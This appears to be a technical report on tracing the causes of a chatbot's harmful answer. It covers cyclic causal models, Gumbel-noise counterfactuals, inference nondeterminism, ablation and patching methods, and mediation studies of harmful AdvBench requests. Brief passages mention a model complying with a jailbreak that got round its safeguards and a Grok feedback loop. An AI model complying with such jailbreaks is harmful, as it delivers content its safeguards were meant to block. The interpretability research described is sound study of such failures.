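The price of a product and the demand for it depend on each other. *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) explains that the process behind such a loop has no cycles over time. A cycle appears when a model approximates the process over time or describes only its equilibrium.

A reviewer does something similar by scoring a whole conversation for the chatbot's flattery and the user's confidence. Each score depends on the other, even though the messages came one at a time. *Conditional independences and causal relations implied by sets of equations* (Blom, van Diepen and Mooij, 2020) discusses a bathtub that shows what such a summary can hide. Water runs in at a constant rate. Widening the drain makes water leave faster, so the level falls until the outflow again equals the inflow. At equilibrium,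 the drain's width affects the water's depth but not the outflow. Someone who compared only the equilibrium states would miss the temporary rise in outflow. In the same way, an ablation might change ten messages without changing the conversation's final score.

Some networks have a cycle in their definition because the activation z has to satisfy z = f(z, x), where x is the input. Such a z is called a fixed point. The computer usually finds it by applying f repeatedly to a starting guess, and a graph with a separate variable for each repetition has no cycle. Ablating a component in one early repetition may not change the final z, but ablating it in every repetition changes the equation that z has to satisfy.

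When agents answer each other, a graph with one variable per agent contains a cycle. Using one variable per message removes the cycle, but requires a log that records the order of the messages and which ones each agent had read.

Feedback can also run through training, because a model's outputs may end up in the data that trains its successor. A similar loop occurred without retraining when Grok 4 picked up the meme that Grok's own "MechaHitler" posts had started. If the graph has one variable for Grok's posts and another for what the web says about Grok, the two form a cycle. Splitting each variable by date turns the cycle into a chain. For a loop through training, the reviewer would need variables for each version's data and weights. The obvious test is to retrain the later version without the earlier outputs, which takes far more compute than an ablation.

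### Solving a model with a cycle

If the records are too poor to unroll the session, the reviewer may have to work with the cycle. The simplest case has two endogenous variables, x and y, that affect each other, and two exogenous ones, u and v:

x = a·y + u

y = b·x + v

Putting the second equation into the first gives

x = (u + a·v) / (1 − ab) and y = (v + b·u) / (1 − ab)

For a = b = 0.5, this becomes x = (4u + 2v)/3 and y = (2u + 4v)/3. If u = 1 and v = 0, then x is 4/3 and y is 2/3. The intervention do(y = 0) breaks the loop and leaves x = 1, so the feedback added one third to x.

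When ab = 1, the formula divides by zero. If a = b = 1, for example, the equations have no solution unless u + v = 0, in which case every value of x is a solution.

Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) note in *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* that such equations can naturally be read as rules that compute each variable's next value from the previous values of the others. Starting from zero with a = b = 0.5, u = 1 and v = 0, x takes the values 1, 1, 1.25, 1.25, 1.31 and so on, approaching 4/3. With a = b = 1, it goes 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and never settles. Saha and colleagues prove that if each update shrinks the distance between any two states by at least some fixed proportion, the model has exactly one solution, and still has exactly one after any intervention that fixes variables. With a = b = 0.5, each update halves that distance.

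A system may never reach a solution even if that solution is unique. For a = b = 2, again with u = 1 and v = 0, the only solution is x = −1/3 and y = −2/3. A system that starts at zero moves further from this solution with every round, so a reviewer who only solved the equations would report a state that never occurred.

An intervention can also destroy a solution, as in an example from the earlier paper by Bongers and colleagues:

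x₁ = x₂ + e₁

x₂ = x₁ + x₃ + e₂

x₃ = −x₁ + e₃

Here x₃ cancels the effect of x₁ on x₂, so x₂ = e₂ + e₃ and the other values follow. The intervention do(x₃ = 1) removes the cancellation, and the remaining equations then contradict each other unless e₁ + e₂ = −1. Ablating a component that keeps a feedback loop stable could likewise make the equations in a reviewer's model contradictory.

Bongers and colleagues (2021) give a condition that prevents this. They call an SCM "simple" if every subset of its equations has exactly one solution for the variables those equations determine, given the values of all the others. Every intervention and counterfactual in a simple model has a well-defined result, and interventions leave the model simple. The model with x and y is simple whenever ab differs from 1, but the three-variable model is not simple, because its equations for x₁ and x₂ on their own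 form a loop with a = b = 1. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since do(y = 0) has a well-defined result even when a = b = 1. All models without cycles are simple, which is a good reason to unroll a session whenever the records allow it.

### Components left out of the graph

A reviewer who draws only a few components may leave out a common cause. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) notes that omitting a common cause can make the exogenous variables of the remaining components dependent on each other, which breaks the assumption that these variables are independent.

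Suppose an early component C responds to the mention of a doctor's approval in 100 of 10,000 conversations. Two later heads, P and Q, both copy C, but only Q raises the harm margin. If the graph contains P and Q but not C, it omits the reason the two heads switch on together. C is then a hidden common cause, and the reviewer should draw a double-headed arrow between P and Q. Leaving out a component on the path from one variable to another is less of a problem, because a single arrow can stand for the whole path. Bongers and colleagues show that, in a simple model, one can remove variables by substituting their solutions into the other equations without changing any answer about the remaining variables.

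Reviewers can't distinguish P from Q using the logs, because both are active in exactly the harmful conversations. Ablating P distinguishes them, because the harm margin does not change. But ablating P and Q does not reveal C, which switches both on and might be the better place for a repair. Leaving causes like C out of the graph is hard to avoid in a transformer, because the residual stream carries the output of every earlier component to all the later ones.

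### A causal graph fitted to a language model

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, had to decide what to do about all these assumptions. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations of many components over many prompts and fits a linear equation to each component:

xⱼ = a₁ⱼx₁ + a₂ⱼx₂ + … + εⱼ

A penalty on the size of the coefficients pushes most of them to zero, and each nonzero coefficient becomes an arrow. The method uses no interventions.

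In this equation, ε is the error from fitting straight lines to a network that computes curves, plus the contributions of components that the graph omits. The equation looks like part of an SCM, but Yin and colleagues reject reading ε as exogenous noise. The same prompt always produces the same activations, so there is no outside noise. The error may also depend on the causes in the equation. For example, if x₂ = x₁² and x₁ is equally often −1, 0 and 1, the best straight line has a slope of zero. The fitted graph then has no arrow from x₁ to x₂, although x₁ completely determines x₂.

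They impose acyclicity. They fix at zero any coefficient that would let a later layer affect an earlier one, and within a layer they place attention before the MLP. This order comes from the network's design, which is much better evidence than a pattern in the data, though they acknowledge that it would miss feedback inside a layer in less common architectures. They also accept that linearity, independent noise and the absence of hidden common causes hold only approximately, so they do not rely on the theorems that would otherwise guarantee a correct graph.

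Yin and colleagues tested CircuitLasso on InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose true graphs are known. Over 17 tasks, it averaged 3.16 errors (arrows missing or wrongly added), compared with 2.98 for the best alternative, which estimates the effects of interventions from gradients. CircuitLasso took 16 seconds per task and the alternative took 49. Both made many errors relative to the size of the true graphs, which had 3.3 arrows on average in the 16 synthetic tasks. CircuitLasso missed an average of 1.9 of these arrows and the alternative missed 1.65. A missing arrow in an estimated graph is therefore weak evidence that one component does not affect another.

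The arrows that appear in the graph also need checking. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, the method linked a feature for hunger and thirst to a later one for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occurred in the same training sentences. A reviewer could use such a graph to choose which components to ablate first, but it summarises thousands of sentences, so it may not show what happened on the one prompt that produced the harmful answer.

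## Account for the randomness in the output

In the two-head example, the network always gave the answer with the higher logit, but most chatbots sample their tokens. Suppose this network also samples its tokens, and that "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers. A harm margin of m then gives "Yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Ablating head A alone leaves the margin at 1, but ablating both heads lowers it to −2, so the probability of "Yes" falls from 0.731 to 0.119.

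Running the altered network many times is enough to estimate the 0.119, which matters for choosing a remedy. But a finding of cause depends on whether the "Yes" that the user acted on would still have appeared with both heads off. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* that reruns are new samples unrelated to the original one, so more of them cannot settle this. A single rerun can be badly misleading. If a reviewer ablates only head A, which leaves the margin unchanged, the rerun will still give "No" 27% of the time.

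### What the two rates leave open

A reviewer can treat the random draw as fixed before the network runs. The same draw may produce "Yes" from only the original network, only the altered one, both or neither. The two rates give the share of draws that produce "Yes" from each network, but not the share that produce it from both. The table shows three possibilities, all with a rate of 0.731 for the original network and 0.119 for the altered one.

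| Overlap between the harmful draws | Harm in both | Harm in original only | Harm in altered only | Harm in neither | Probability of necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 0.119 | 0.612 | 0 | 0.269 | 0.837 |
| As if the two draws were independent | 0.087 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 0.237 | 0.881 |
| None | 0 | 0.731 | 0.119 | 0.150 | 1 |

The probability of necessity, a term of Pearl's, is the chance that the harm would not have occurred under the intervention, given that it did occur without it. Here it is the share of draws that are harmful in the original network only, divided by 0.731. If p is the original rate and q the altered rate, the overlap can be no larger than q, so at least p − q of the draws are harmful in the original only. This gives

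(p − q)/p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ (1 − q)/p

where a lower limit below 0 counts as 0 and an upper limit above 1 counts as 1. In the example the limits are 0.837 and 1, and no number of further runs would narrow them.

The range can be much wider. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives a two-valued example in which the probability that the intervention would have prevented the outcome could be anything from 0 to 1, but this requires an intervention that doesn't lower the outcome's rate. If the intervention at least halves the rate, the probability is at least one half. That is enough for a reviewer who only has to show that the intervention would more likely than not have prevented the harm, provided the estimates of the two rates are good. Wang and colleagues required their edits to at least halve the harm rate, so their test also supports a claim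 about the individual session.

### Adding Gumbel noise to the logits

To get a single figure, the reviewer needs a model of how tokens are sampled. Ravfogel and colleagues draw an independent value for each token in the vocabulary from the Gumbel distribution, in which the chance of a value below x is e to the power −e⁻ˣ. They add each value to its token's logit and choose the token with the highest total. This procedure, called the Gumbel-max trick, selects each token with exactly its ordinary sampling probability. All the randomness is now in the exogenous noise, and the rest of the model consists of fixed equations.

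If someone saved the noise, the reviewer can add it to the altered network's logits and read off the answer. Otherwise, Ravfogel and colleagues infer it from the text:

1. At each position in the recorded text, compute the original network's logits.
2. Draw a total for the token that actually appeared. It comes from a Gumbel distribution shifted by the logarithm of the sum of e^logit over the whole vocabulary, which is how the highest total is distributed.
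3. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the winning total.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its total to get its noise.
5. Run the altered network and add the same noise to its logits at each position, with new noise if the new text outruns the old.

Different noise values can produce the same text, so the reviewer has to repeat the procedure many times and count how often the harm disappears. The next table shows two repeats. The original logits are 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", and the ablation lowers the "Yes" logit to −2.

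| Noise for "Yes" | Noise for "No" | Original totals (Yes, No) | Totals after ablation (Yes, No) | Answer after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.9, 0.4 | −1.1, 0.4 | No |
| 2.5 | −0.3 | 3.5, −0.3 | 0.5, −0.3 | Yes |

With two tokens, only the difference L between the two noise values matters. The chance that L exceeds x is 1/(1 + eˣ). The original network answers "Yes" when L is above −1, which has probability 0.731, and the altered network does so when L is above 2, which has probability 0.119. Every draw above 2 is also above −1, so the two networks' "Yes" answers overlap as much as they can, and the probability of necessity is (0.731 − 0.119)/0.731 = 0.837.

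The figure equals the lower limit because, with shared noise, an ablation that lowers the margin cannot turn a "No" into a "Yes". Statisticians call this property monotonicity, and Ravfogel and colleagues note that with two outcomes it determines the answer.

### The same draw or a fresh one

Beckers objects to treating the Gumbel model as the general meaning of a counterfactual. On his view, a language model is meant to be a set of probabilities, so its tokens are truly random and the details of the sampling software are irrelevant. To find out how it would have answered a different prompt, one gives it that prompt and samples again. He proves that this follows from his theory for any change to the prompt. Every token depends on the whole prompt, so the original run contains no information about which tokens would have been drawn after the change. In the example, sampling again gives a probability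 of necessity of 1 − 0.119 = 0.881.

The fresh draw has the advantage of working with any chatbot, including those whose logits are secret. Beckers also argues that people who want an explanation look for changes that alter the output, and shared noise makes such changes harder to find because it favours outputs close to the original.

He leaves interventions inside the network to future work, and a fresh draw is less suitable for them. Under his general rule, a variable keeps its actual value if all its direct causes keep theirs, and otherwise the model draws it again. If an ablation lowers the margin from 1 to 0.999, the logits have changed, so the model draws the output again and the component's probability of necessity is 27%. Shared noise gives about 0.03%, which is far more sensible for a component that barely matters. New draws caused the same problem in Mahale's four-step chain.

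With three or more tokens, sharing the draw is not enough, because the method of sampling also matters. A common alternative to Gumbel noise lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks the token at a random point. Suppose an ablation changes the probabilities as follows:

| Token, in order along the line | Original | After ablation |
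|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "No" | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| "Yes" | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The point 0.65 gives "Yes" before the ablation and "No" after it, although "No" has lost three quarters of its probability and "Yes" only one quarter. If the order were "Yes", "Maybe", "No", this ablation could never turn a "Yes" into a "No". Whether the ablation would have corrected the answer therefore depends on the order of tokens in the vocabulary. Gumbel noise prevents this kind of switch, because the output can change to another token only if the intervention raises the ratio of that token's probability to the original token's. This property is called counterfactual stability.

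Other samplers are stable too, and they can give different answers. Ravfogel and colleagues show that the noise must be Gumbel if each token's total is its logit plus independent noise from one common distribution. They defend that premise mainly by its long use in research on human choice, which is a weak reason to think it holds for a computer program. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) gives a better reason by reporting that most modern inference engines, the programs that run trained models, already sample by adding Gumbel noise to the logits because this is efficient on graphics chips.

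This also weakens one of Beckers's examples. Three outcomes originally have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The middle one occurs, and the intervention then changes the probabilities to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. A fresh draw gives the last outcome a 60% chance, while shared Gumbel noise gives it 65%. Beckers says nothing in the observation justifies the extra five percentage points. But if the engine uses Gumbel noise, the observation provides information about that noise. Neither remaining outcome was selected in the original draw, so neither had very large noise, and the difference between their logits has more effect on which one is drawn.

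### Side effects of common interventions

Sharing the noise between the two runs also means that any difference in the text comes from the intervention, since an intervention that does nothing would reproduce the original word for word. Ravfogel and colleagues used this to examine how precise some popular interventions are. They had GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, both small by current standards, continue 500 Wikipedia sentences from their first five words. They then inferred the noise behind each continuation and worked out what the altered model would have written with the same noise.

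One intervention, MEMIT, rewrites a fact by making a small change to the weights of the MLP layers. The researchers used it to change the location of the Louvre from Paris to Rome and, separately, that of koalas from Australia to New Zealand. Other interventions steered activations towards honesty or from male towards female biographies. The last intervention was ordinary training to follow instructions. Few Wikipedia sentences concern the Louvre or koalas, so a precise edit should have left nearly all of them unchanged. MEMIT was the most precise of the interventions, yet its counterfactual texts still differed from the originals by 10% to 15% in edit distance, a count of the changes needed to turn one text into the other. In one case, the koala edit changed a moth's location from south-eastern Mexico to "south-eastern Switzerland".

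Edit distance overstates some of these effects. A changed word becomes input to every later word, and if the new text is one word longer, each later word gets the noise originally used for the word after it. A harmless rewording can therefore produce as large an edit distance as a new falsehood. Even so, an ablation that removes a harmful answer may also change much of the remaining output, and a reviewer who looks only at the harmful word won't notice those changes.

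The researchers also tested the Louvre edit on 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris. With the original noise, 54.6% of the new sentences placed it in Rome and 45.4% still placed it in Paris. Some also unintentionally changed other details. For example, a sentence that originally had Bernard le Gendre founding the museum in 1308 now credited Pope Hadrian in 1108.

### Seeds, rounding and other users' requests

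The Gumbel model assumes that the noise is independent from token to token and comes from outside the system. But in practice a computer calculates the noise deterministically from a seed. Beckers notes that the seed may come from the time of day or be fixed in the code. If it is fixed, all conversations share the same noise, and rerunning a prompt a hundred times doesn't show how often the harm occurs. For one conversation, a seed that doesn't depend on the prompt works as well as outside noise.

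A logged seed lets the reviewer use the actual noise instead of inferring it, so the probability of necessity for that case becomes 0 or 1. In the two-token example, the reviewer would check whether L was above 2. Beckers considered this kind of reconstruction impractical, but Karvonen and colleagues report that vLLM, a widely used inference engine, accepts a seed as a standard setting. *Gumbel Machine* (2026), which generates altered versions of student writing, instead records the noise values and replays them after changing the prompt. A seed takes far less space than the noise values, which number 50 million for a 500-token answer and a vocabulary of 100,000.

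Using the same seed reproduces the noise, but the logits can still vary because computers round their results, and the order of an addition can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) recommends higher-precision numbers, which reduce these differences but may not eliminate them.

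The order changes mainly because of other people's requests. A server processes many requests together in a batch, and its programs split up the sums differently depending on the batch size. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab, which identified the varying load as the primary reason that nearly all such services give inconsistent results. In the company's best-known test, which Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the token with the highest logit, and produced 80 different texts. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that small differences in the sums can spread through the layers and from one token to the next until a token changes.

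If rounding shifts the harm margin by at most 0.01, it can change a one-token answer only when L lies within 0.01 of −1, which happens in about 0.4% of draws. The risk accumulates over a longer answer. Karvonen and colleagues found that more than 98% of tokens matched when a second machine used the same seed, but they checked each position against the recorded text, so one mismatch could not cause another. If every token had an independent 2% chance of differing, a 100-token rerun that continued from its own output would match completely only 13% of the time.

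Rounding differences do not quite meet the theory's assumption that outside noise is independent. Two conversations in the same batch share its size, so a graph of both should connect their logits with a double-headed arrow. If one agent starts dozens of others on the same server, its actions affect the load and therefore the rounding. The batch can have a more serious effect on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Karvonen and colleagues explain that these parts have limited capacity, so other users' text can affect which of them a token uses. Rerunning the prompt alone may then perform a different computation, and higher precision would not prevent this.

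Engineers can remove most of this dependence. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls a server batch-invariant if the output for one request doesn't depend on which others share its batch. Thinking Machines Lab wrote batch-invariant programs and got identical results in 1,000 runs of Qwen3-8B, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The programs added about 61.5% to the running time, which the developers of SGLang, an inference engine, later cut to about 34%. *LLM-42* describes a system that guarantees identical results only for selected requests, with overhead roughly proportional to their share of the traffic. That might suit a provider that wants exact records for medical questions but not for recipes. Installing such a system after an incident makes the reviewer's own experiments repeatable, but it doesn't recover the rounding in the original run.

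Before drawing conclusions from a logged seed, a reviewer should check that the log is correct. Karvonen and colleagues' method does this by feeding the recorded text to the model, adding the seed's noise to the model's token scores at each position, and measuring how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total. The test clearly detects a wrong seed, or a copy of the model with its weights compressed to 4 bits, within 100 to 500 tokens. Smaller errors are harder to detect. On a mixture-of-experts model running on several kinds of hardware, the standard version of the test could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 in place of 1.0.

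The check can also reveal that the sampler caused the problem. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the sampler from choosing the most likely tokens, so some English prompts got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters. A reviewer who assumed that sampling added only harmless noise would have searched the network for a cause that was in the sampler.

### Which counterfactual claims the evidence supports

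In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that counterfactual claims about language models are "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". Their example is a model that refuses some harmful requests. A researcher can show that certain activations predict refusal, or that overwriting them changes how often the model refuses. But suppose the model complied with a particular jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round its safeguards. To say which change in the activations would have made it refuse, the researcher also has to specify everything that stays the same.

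Joshi and colleagues say that if ablating a group of components changes a model's average behaviour over many prompts, this does not show that those components were necessary for one specific output. They say that standard activation patching only intervenes, without first inferring the outside factors in the actual run and then holding them fixed.

This criticism seems too strong for a single pass through the network on a logged prompt. The text and the weights determine every activation, so apart from rounding there are no outside factors left to infer. When the reviewer ablates the component, the resulting logits are the counterfactual logits for that case. The refusal example allows such a claim about one forward pass. Joshi and colleagues list it as an open question when patching a transformer gives the same result as a true counterfactual, and a deterministic pass on a logged prompt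 looks like the clearest case where it does.

The criticism is much stronger when the text was sampled and the noise was not recorded, as the range from 0.837 to 1 shows. It also applies to claims that a result holds for other prompts, or that a component stands for a concept such as refusal. Such overstatement appears to be common. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers on model internals and judged that readers could take about half of the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. That count depends on reading words like "encodes" as causal, which the researchers who used them may not have intended.

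### What a reviewer can rerun exactly

The table assumes that the reviewer has the full prompt, the recorded output and the original weights.

| What the reviewer wants to know | Further records needed | What the rerun gives |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and harm margin on the recorded text | software, hardware | the original values, apart from rounding and any effects of the batch |
| The token sampled at one position | also the seed and sampling settings | nearly always the original token |
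| The whole answer after an ablation | also the seed and sampling settings | one definite text, which rounding may alter |
| The whole answer after an ablation, with no seed | a model of the noise | a probability |
| What the user would have done after a different answer | none would be enough | nothing |

The bottom row limits any finding about the harm itself. The user in the medicines case might have taken both drugs even after reading "No", and nobody can rerun that decision. Park and Lee remark, in another context, that a counterfactual can have a precise mathematical definition even if no experiment can produce it. A finding from inside the network therefore covers only the chatbot's answer, and linking that answer to the illness requires other evidence.

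When no seed survives, a careful report would give both rates, the limits they imply and the noise model behind any single figure. In the example, the harmful answer had a probability of 0.731 with the heads on and 0.119 with them off, so ablating them would have prevented this particular answer with a probability of at least 0.837. The report should also give the harm margin before and after the ablation, which a missing seed doesn't affect because the network computes the margin before any random draw. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly compares token probabilities instead of finished text to study inconsistent outputs, which allows a finer analysis of how much two runs differ.

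## Ablate components and measure the effect

In the two-head example, ablating a head meant switching it off. A real activation can take many values, and the size of the effect depends on the replacement value, what the reviewer compares the harmful run with, and the metric. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) notes that researchers often leave such choices implicit.

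### Setting up the experiment

An ablation experiment has six steps:

1. Choose the harmful output and the point in the text where it began. In the medicines case, this is the token "Yes".
2. Choose a safe run for comparison, usually the same network's response to a slightly different prompt.
3. Choose a component.
4. Choose the value that will replace the component's activation.
5. Choose a measure of effect, such as the harm margin.
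6. Run the network on the harmful prompt with the replacement in place, let all later components respond, and record how far the measure moves.

The experiment's findings depend heavily on the choice of safe run. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If the replacement activations come from an Italian version of the sentence, the experiment finds components that track the language. If they come from "The Louvre is in", it finds components that deal with the landmark. It misses any component that behaves the same way on both prompts, however much the answer depends on that component. In the medicines case, changing "my doctor approved this" to "my doctor rejected this" would locate the components that carry the approval, while changing one of the medicines would locate those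 that identify the drugs. The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, so that every position in one has a counterpart in the other.

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with a large component, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and then moving to heads and neurons. Step 6 measures the total effect. To find out whether one component affects another directly, they recommend path patching, which sends the replacement value to only one later component while the others still receive the original.

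*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring effects with a difference between two logits, such as the harm margin. Probabilities can hide large effects. Suppose "Yes" and "No" are the only possible answers and the margin is 6, so "Yes" has a probability of 0.998. Ablating a component that added 2 points to the margin lowers the probability only to 0.982. Ablating one that subtracted 2 points raises it only to 0.9997, so a reviewer who looked at probabilities could easily miss a component that reduced the probability of the harmful answer.

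One token is a poor measure when the harm lies in a whole paragraph of bad advice. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) develops a method for behaviour spread over a long response. A simpler option is to extend the harm margin to whole answers by taking the log-probability of the harmful answer minus that of a safe one. For one-token answers, this equals the difference between their logits.

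### Which value to put in

| Method | Replacement value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | zero | What if the component contributed nothing? |
| Mean ablation | its average over a reference set of prompts | What if it contributed its usual amount, whatever the prompt? |
| Resample ablation | its value on a randomly chosen prompt | What if it carried information about some other prompt? |
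| Patching from a matched prompt | its value on the safe partner | Does it carry the difference between these two prompts? |

The names are not standard. Heimersheim and Nanda, for example, use "resample ablation" for patching from a prompt that the researcher has chosen.

Zero is the easiest replacement value to use but the hardest to justify, because there is no reason to expect it to be a neutral state for a component, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits an activation into its average and its deviation from that average on the current prompt. If a head's activation averages 3 and is 4 on the harmful prompt, mean ablation removes the deviation of 1, the only part specific to this prompt. Zero ablation also removes the 3 that later layers have received on nearly every prompt since training, so it may damage abilities unrelated to the incident.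 *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) considers zero ablation principled mainly for units that are normally at zero. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, recommends zero ablation when no matched pair is available.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, explain why the methods disagree. Replacing an activation can do damage by deletion, which removes information about the prompt that later components needed, or by spoofing, which inserts misleading information, for instance by making the network treat the prompt as a different one. A reviewer who wants to know how much the network relied on a component needs the effect of deletion alone, but the measured effect includes both. Li and Janson therefore propose optimal ablation, which searches for the constant value that changes the network's outputs least on average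 over a set of prompts. This constant already contains no information about the prompt, so if another constant, or a value drawn without regard to the prompt, does more damage, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with the indirect-object task, in which the model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. By this measure, at least two thirds of a typical effect came from the replacement value rather than the loss of the component's information. Zero ablation also ranked the components quite differently from patching with matched prompts. Its rank correlation with patching was 0.59, compared with 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling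 and 0.91 for optimal ablation.

Optimal ablation is uninformative if the constant is chosen on the incident's prompt alone, because the constant that changes the output least is then the original activation, which changes nothing. The reviewer has to find the constant on a wider set of prompts and then apply it to the incident. If the harmful answer disappears even with this constant, that is good evidence that the network needed the information the component carried about the prompt.

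### The dose scale

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacement values on one scale. They developed it to study self-repair, in which later components make up for part of what an ablation removed, but it is useful for any ablation with a matched pair of prompts. Let a(x) be the component's activation on the harmful prompt and a(x′) its activation on the safe partner, both single numbers. Their midpoint is c = (a(x) + a(x′))/2 and their difference is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). Replacing the activation with a value v then gives a dose of

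λ(v) = 2(c − v)/Δ

Ahmad and colleagues call a dose of +1 clean because it leaves the original activation unchanged. A dose of −1 fully swaps in the partner's activation. A dose of 0 sets the activation to the midpoint of the two, which removes the difference between the prompts.

If a(x) = 4 and a(x′) = 2, the midpoint is 3 and the difference is −2, so setting the activation to zero gives a dose of 2 × (3 − 0)/(−2) = −3. This moves the activation by 4, twice the distance of a full swap. The table below assumes that the harm margin starts at 1 and that each unit of activation contributes 0.4 to it. The average of 3.5 and the random prompt's value of 4.5 are also made up.

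| Replacement | Value | Dose | Harm margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +1 | 1.0 | harmful |
| Average over other prompts | 3.5 | +0.5 | 0.8 | harmful |
| Midpoint | 3 | 0 | 0.6 | harmful |
| Matched safe prompt | 2 | −1 | 0.2 | harmful |
| A random prompt | 4.5 | +1.5 | 1.2 | harmful |
| Zero | 0 | −3 | −0.6 | safe |

The answer stayed harmful when this component's output was replaced with its output on the safe prompt, so the difference between those two outputs was not enough to decide the answer. Replacing it with the output on the random prompt made the harm margin larger. A reviewer who used only zero ablation would report that the harmful answer depended on this component.

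Ahmad and colleagues measured the doses in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed only in the fact they asserted. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the effect on the verdict. Mean ablation of these neurons gave a dose near 0 on average when the reference set was balanced between true and false statements. For single pairs, the dose reached a magnitude of 5.1 because the formula divides by Δ and some pairs had very similar activations. Resampling from a balanced set was equally likely to cause almost no change or almost a full swap, depending on whether the random statement was true or false.

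Halving the effect measured at a dose of −3 gives the effect of a swap in the table, where the margin changes linearly with the dose, but it could give the wrong answer in the real models. There, the contributions of most of the later components that the researchers examined changed almost linearly between +1 and −1 but levelled off beyond −1. The study covered a single task read at one token, so nobody yet knows whether the same range applies to long answers. Calculating a dose needs only the two unaltered runs, so a reviewer can do it before ablating anything and report it beside the effect. If the two activations are equal, there is no dose, and that pair of prompts can't be used to test the component by patching.

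### Patching in both directions

Causal mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable, called the mediator. Here the cause is the change from the safe prompt x′ to the harmful prompt x, and the mediator is a component C. Let m(x) be the harm margin on prompt x, and m(x, C(x′)) the margin when the network runs on x but C has its value from x′. There are two ways to measure the indirect effect through C:

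N = m(x) − m(x, C(x′))

S = m(x′, C(x)) − m(x′)

N comes from patching the safe value into the harmful run and tests whether C's harmful activation was necessary. S comes from patching the harmful value into the safe run and tests whether that activation was sufficient. The two can disagree completely:

| Example | N | S |
|---|---|---|
| Head A, with head B as a backup (m = 3A + 3B − 2) | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − (−2) = 3 |
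| Head A, when A and another head E must both be active (m = 3AE − 2) | 1 − (−2) = 3 | −2 − (−2) = 0 |

In the incident with the backup, ablating head A changes nothing, but patching A's activation into the safe run is enough to produce the harmful answer. A reviewer who patches in both directions would therefore notice A, though this doesn't settle whether to call A a cause.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) call N the natural indirect effect and S the pure indirect effect, though usage of these names varies. They prove that the gap between N and S measures how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the network. The gap is small when the two prompts produce similar activations, or when the later layers respond almost linearly. In GPT-2 small, N and S ranked the attention heads almost identically (a correlation of 0.996)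 when the prompts differed only in whether one noun was singular or plural. On the indirect-object task, with all the names changed, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. These results are a good argument for patching in both directions whenever the safe prompt differs from the harmful one by more than a word or two.

### Mediation analysis of harmful requests

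Ganguli and Moraffah (2026), in *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?*, applied this kind of analysis to six small models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 families, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. A language model had written a harmless partner for each request by changing a few keywords. The researchers ran both prompts, patched activations from the harmless run into the harmful one, and compared the probabilities of the next token. Their distance |P − Q| adds up the absolute differences between two sets of token probabilities, and the indirect effect of a component is

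IE = |P_harmful − P_harmless| − |P_patched − P_harmless|

The effect is positive if the patch brings the probabilities closer to those of the harmless run.

Patching late layers had the largest positive effects, patching middle layers had almost none, and patching the last layer had a negative effect in every model. Within the late layers, the effects came from the MLPs and were about 0.15 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.25 in Qwen2.5-3B, but only 0.01 in Llama-3.2-3B. Attention had little effect except in the first and last layers, where patching it moved the output further from the harmless run. The last quarter of the prompt had a larger effect than the other three. Ganguli and Moraffah conclude that harmful generation results mainly from failures in late MLPs, which send a signal to a sparse set of neurons in the last layer.

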